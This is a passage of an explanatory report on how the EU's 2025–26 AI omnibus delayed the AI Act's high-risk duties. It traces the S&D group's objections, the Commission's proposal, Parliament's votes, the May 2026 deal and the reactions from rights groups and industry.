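The group also complained that the Commission was amending the Act before it was fully in force and "without fact-based assessment". It said this broke the Commission's commitment to Better Regulation, the Commission's own principles for preparing laws. Under these principles, the Commission normally assesses the impact of major proposals. The Commission had not yet published its supporting evidence when the group wrote this.

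In slides for the Council of the European Union, the Commission said it had gathered opinion through three public consultations, one of them on AI, a general call for evidence, "reality checks" with those affected by the rules, and a panel of small and medium-sized firms. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the package on 19 November, has about 15 pages on the AI Act, including a section on estimated impacts.

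The Commission did not produce a full impact assessment, holding that merely technical changes did not need one. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, accused the Commission of using a procedure for minor amendments to make far-reaching ones. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* agrees that the changes are substantive and criticises the lack of a proper assessment.

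The working document also supports the group's argument about timing. The Commission planned to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, and on the same day as the omnibus it launched a "Digital Fitness Check", a broad review of the combined effect of EU digital laws. It therefore proposed its amendments before either study could inform them. It also acknowledged that stakeholders often wanted clarity about the rules more than changes to them, which was close to the group's position.

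Nobody can collect evidence of how a duty works before it applies, so the group's demand for evidence, taken strictly, would have ruled out any correction before August 2026, however obvious the problem. The late standards and missing authorities were easy to verify, and Niestadt names both as causes of delay in applying the Act. They justified discussing the date, but not letting companies register fewer systems or do less about AI literacy, because those duties do not depend on the standards.

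### How far the group stood alone

Renew and the Greens both sent letters on 12 November, the day after the Social Democrats sent theirs. All three groups criticised the data-protection changes, but they agreed less on the AI Act.

The Greens took a similar position to the Social Democrats. Their ten signatories, including both co-presidents, opposed stopping the clock, cutting registration and dropping the rules on AI literacy, and they defended the fundamental rights impact assessment. They did not mention Annex III or the use of sensitive data to correct bias. They rejected "any attempt" to open the EU's digital laws to deregulation but, like the Social Democrats, accepted targeted clarifications where duties overlap.

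In Renew Europe's *Digital Package* (2025), by contrast, the group's president, Valérie Hayer, and four colleagues said they fully supported the Commission's aim of boosting competitiveness through simplification. They asked in general terms that changes to the AI Act not undermine fundamental rights, but their only specific objection was to ending registration for systems whose providers had exempted themselves. They did not object to a delay or mention Article 27. Like the Social Democrats, they wanted the Commission to base substantial changes on evidence and an impact assessment.

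Stieffatre's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan* also reports that Leïla Chaibi of the Left planned to ask the Commission about the influence of American technology lobbyists on the omnibus. About thirty members from the Left, the Greens and S&D were to co-sign her question. The article reports no protest from the EPP, although Voss had signed the March letter on the code of practice.

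The Social Democrats had allies against the omnibus as a whole but few against the delay. Together with the Greens and the Left they had 235 seats, far short of a majority. Renew agreed with them on registration, but even its votes would not have been enough, and it was an unreliable partner because it liked much of the rest of the package. Hahn, who had signed both the March letter with Benifei and Renew's letter in November, welcomed the "much needed simplification" in the Commission's proposal on 19 November (Renew Europe (2025)).

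## From the Commission's proposal to the votes on the delay, November 2025 to June 2026

The Commission presented the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025, eight days after the group's letter. The part that amends the AI Act, known as the AI omnibus, would have postponed the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and August 2027. It tied their new start to the missing standards instead of just setting later dates.

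### A countdown with a backstop

Under the proposal, the Commission would first adopt a decision confirming that the standards and other support for companies were available. The duties would then start six months later for Annex III systems and 12 months later for Annex I systems, according to Lawfare. If the Commission took too long, the duties would start anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The postponement also covered fundamental rights impact assessments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

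A CV-screening tool falls under Annex III, and an insulin pump that uses AI to set the dose falls under Annex I. Suppose the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027.

| | CV-screening tool | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of the duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start after a decision on 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Start without a timely decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

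A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the CV tool, because the backstop would have passed before the six months were up. For the pump, the same was true of a decision after 2 August 2027.

Under the mechanism, companies would not have had to comply before they had standards, and people would have been protected sooner if the standards came early. But companies could not have planned for a particular day, and the maker of the CV tool might have had only six months' notice. The group's complaint about legal uncertainty was therefore stronger against this mechanism than against a delay to a fixed date.

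### From planned rejection to a broad mandate

The S&D group first responded that the package "would recklessly undermine the EU's digital legal framework", as quoted in Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. The article reports that S&D, the Greens and the Left were already planning to reject the Commission's proposals, while the EPP welcomed them. Renew had "major concerns" but liked some of the measures for businesses. Germany and France both supported postponing parts of the AI Act by a year.

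Agence Europe also thought that the EPP might pass the omnibus with the far right. That same month, the EPP had used far-right votes to loosen a law on companies' duty to prevent abuses in their supply chains, as Vauchez (2026) recounts in *Omnibus to Nowhere*.

The rapporteurs' names became known in January 2026, and neither rapporteur was from S&D. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, took the bill for the Internal Market committee, and Michael McNamara of Renew for Civil Liberties. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) quotes Kokalari's promise to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". McNamara had already called a delay "acceptable". Without a rapporteur of its own, S&D had a weaker bargaining position than on the original Act.

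The two committees nonetheless reached a compromise that most of the group could support, and adopted it on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* sets out the main changes. The committees replaced the countdown with fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, "to ensure predictability and legal certainty". They also proposed banning "nudifier" systems, which use AI to make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Providers of generative AI already on the market would have until 2 November 2026 to add watermarks, three months less than the Commission had proposed.

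The fixed dates were the same as the Commission's backstops, so Parliament was proposing the longest delay the Commission's text allowed. It gave up the chance of an earlier start in exchange for certainty, though an earlier start may have been unlikely anyway, since most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

McNamara said he was glad to have a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties". Kokalari called for "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules". The Socialists and Democrats had said they firmly opposed stopping the clock.

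On 26 March the full Parliament approved the mandate by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) lists 101 S&D members in favour, 2 against and 3 abstaining. Lucia Annunziata of Italy and Estelle Ceulemans of Belgium voted against. Nora Mebarek of France, Cecilia Strada of Italy and Birgit Sippel of Germany abstained. Three more French members, Christophe Clergeau, Murielle Laurent and Chloé Ridel, voted in favour but later recorded that they had meant to abstain. Such corrections do not change the official result.

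Sippel was one of the six signatories of the November letter. Two others, Alex Agius Saliba and Christel Schaldemose, voted for the mandate, and the remaining three, including Benifei, do not appear among the voters.

In the same roll call, the EPP kept to its agreement with the centre, although it could have tried to build a majority with the right. The three groups to its right supplied nearly all the votes for an amendment to Article 113, which sets the Act's application dates. Almost every EPP member who took part voted against it, together with S&D, Renew, the Greens and the Left, and it failed by 438 votes to 189. Amendments on the powers of the AI Office failed in the same way. The three groups on the right then voted for the mandate anyway, which is why the majority was so large.

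### The deal of 7 May

The Council had settled its position on 13 March, so the trilogue could begin at once. The main obstacle was machinery, because Germany wanted AI in machines to follow the EU's machinery law instead of the AI Act. Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026) blames the postponement of what should have been the last round of talks on Chancellor Friedrich Merz's attempt to exempt German industry. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks.

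Germany was not alone in wanting this, according to Parliament's lead negotiator, Kokalari. In Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, Kokalari says that Parliament had wanted to transfer 12 pieces of legislation to sectoral rules, but that "the Council has only accepted the machinery regulation". The Greens said that the deal had blocked further demands from German industry. But most Greens and Social Democrats had supported Parliament's March mandate, which asked for lighter duties on medical devices, toys and radio equipment, so the governments kept more of the original Act on this point than Parliament had requested.

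The table below compares the demands in the S&D Group's letter with the proposal and the law. The last column relies on Agence Europe and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), an official summary of the text Parliament adopted in June.

| The group's demand | The Commission's proposal | The final law |
|---|---|---|
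| No delay | A countdown, ending by 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| No removal of Article 27 | Assessment kept but postponed | No removal listed; postponed with the other high-risk duties |
| No change to Annex III or the definitions | Machinery still under the AI Act | No change to Annex III listed; narrower definition of "safety component"; machinery moved to its own law |
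| More AI literacy work by companies | More responsibility for the Commission and member states, less for companies | Outcome not listed in the summary |
| No cut in registration duties | No registration of systems that providers exempt themselves | Registration restored, with less information to submit |
| No wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | Wider use, without the "strict necessity" test | Wider use, but only where strictly necessary |

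Parliament had entered the talks asking for a binding duty on providers to train their staff in AI literacy, with support from the Commission and member states, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In its letter, the group had wanted deployers to do more as well.

Because registration was restored, a provider that exempts its own Annex III system must still enter it in the EU database, where others can question that decision. The final rule on sensitive data is a more even compromise. A deployer may now use data about disability or ethnic origin to test a system for bias, as the Commission proposed, but must show that it cannot test for bias without such data.

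### Safety components and machinery

The new definition of "safety component", which affects AI built into products, covers only systems that are likely to harm the health and safety of people or property. An AI function that assists the user or improves performance does not automatically make a product high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. Much of this was already true under the original Act. The change may help companies with borderline products, but they still have to work out what would happen if the AI failed.

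The machinery exemption goes further, because makers of machines no longer have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules directly. Instead, the Commission may add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery law through a delegated act, a measure that it drafts itself under powers from Parliament and the Council. It has until 2 August 2028 to do so. Parliament promises "an equivalent level of health and safety" in its summary.

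Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe an accident that could happen in the meantime. A forklift uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. When a worker steps out from behind boxes, the system does not recognise him and the forklift does not brake. Nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no record. The AI Act's logging and data-quality rules would have addressed this problem from August 2027. Until the new rules arrive, manufacturers can voluntarily follow the Act's technical standards, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

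How much protection workers lose depends on the delegated act. If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements faithfully and on time, forklifts will be only slightly behind lifts and medical devices, for which the duties start on 2 August 2028. The law also lets the Commission limit the AI Act's application in other sectors where product-safety rules contain similar requirements, so the Act's scope may shrink further without a vote on a new law. The Commission has until August 2027 to adopt those measures.

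### The votes of June

On 2 June the two committees approved the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The plenary followed on 16 June with 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks the result down by group:

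| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| **S&D** | **114** | **4** | **11** |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Conservatives | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The majority was smaller than in March mainly because the right withdrew its support. The three groups to the right of the EPP accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. S&D support also fell, from 95 to 88 percent of the group's voting members.

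French members account for part of that dissent. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the French Socialists "largely abstained" and also that they voted against the trilogue agreement. Only four S&D members voted against it, so at most a few French Socialists can have done so. Most French members of Renew also abstained. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained, but that figure covers all parties, including the far right.

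S&D could not have defeated the law by itself. At this stage a bill needs only a majority of the votes cast for or against. If the 114 S&D members who voted for the law had voted against it, it would still have passed by 309 votes to 171, with all other votes unchanged. If the 35 Greens had switched too, it would have passed by 274 to 206.

The Council adopted the law on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). That was less than five weeks before the original deadline for Annex III systems.

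### Why most of the group voted yes

One has to infer the group's reasons from the circumstances. The approaching deadline was probably the most important reason. When Parliament voted, the high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply in 47 days and the standards were not ready. In November the group could ask the Commission to finish the standards instead of postponing the duties. By June that was no longer possible, and a vote against the deal would have been a vote to apply the duties without the standards. Many members may have thought this worse than a delay, especially one with a fixed end date.

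The ban on nudifiers also made the deal harder to reject. It followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and applies from 2 December 2026. It prohibits systems made to produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent, and also covers providers that do not build in reasonable safeguards against such use. The Greens and Renew both led their announcements of the deal with the ban. Renew argued in *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to “nudifiers”* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) that the omnibus raised the standard of user protection. That is true of intimate images, but the ban does not protect job applicants, who must wait another 16 months for the rules on CV-screening tools.

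The S&D's fear that the EPP would form a majority with the right may have mattered more at the start than at the end. After the November 2025 vote on supply chains, S&D members had good reason to think the EPP would go ahead without them, and a compromise in committee gave them some influence over the text. By June most of the right was abstaining, so the EPP had no right-wing majority for this deal. If the centre had rejected it, the EPP might have sought a looser text with the right, but there was hardly time to negotiate one before August.

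The group could also cite concessions, because the negotiators had restored registration and the strict test for sensitive data, two of the points in its letter.

### Objections from both sides

Digital rights organisations still wanted Parliament to reject the deal. In *EU: AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards*, Amnesty International, EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others argue that the omnibus "should never have been put forward". They object both to its contents and to the precedent, because companies that can get a law reopened before it applies have a reason to lobby against the next one too. In *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, Naranjo and Day call the deal an ominous sign for the separate omnibus on data protection, which was still under negotiation.

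The argument about precedent is serious, and restoring the safeguards does not resolve it. Parliament could have let the duties start on time, but the standards and some national authorities were still missing. An on-time start would therefore have been hard on careful companies, and there may have been little enforcement in the first months.

Critics of regulation thought the law changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She believes that the Act is too strict on high-risk systems, and that the EU has gained time without dealing with the problem. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had wanted "bolder" action from the outset. It told Euronews in November 2025 that the Commission should also have raised the computing threshold above which an AI model counts as a systemic risk. By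 July, Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry was complaining that the EU's deregulation was too slow, and rights groups that it went too far.

Raposo's description fits the maker of a CV-screening tool, who gets 16 more months before facing much the same duties as before. It does not fit the maker of a forklift, who is no longer subject to the AI Act's high-risk regime and does not yet know what rules will replace it.

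In its October 2026 statement on AI governance, the S&D Group said that it had opposed deregulation disguised as simplification. This fairly describes its letter and its first response to the omnibus. It is harder to reconcile with the vote of 16 June, when Agius Saliba, who spoke for the group in October, and 113 of his colleagues voted for the delay.
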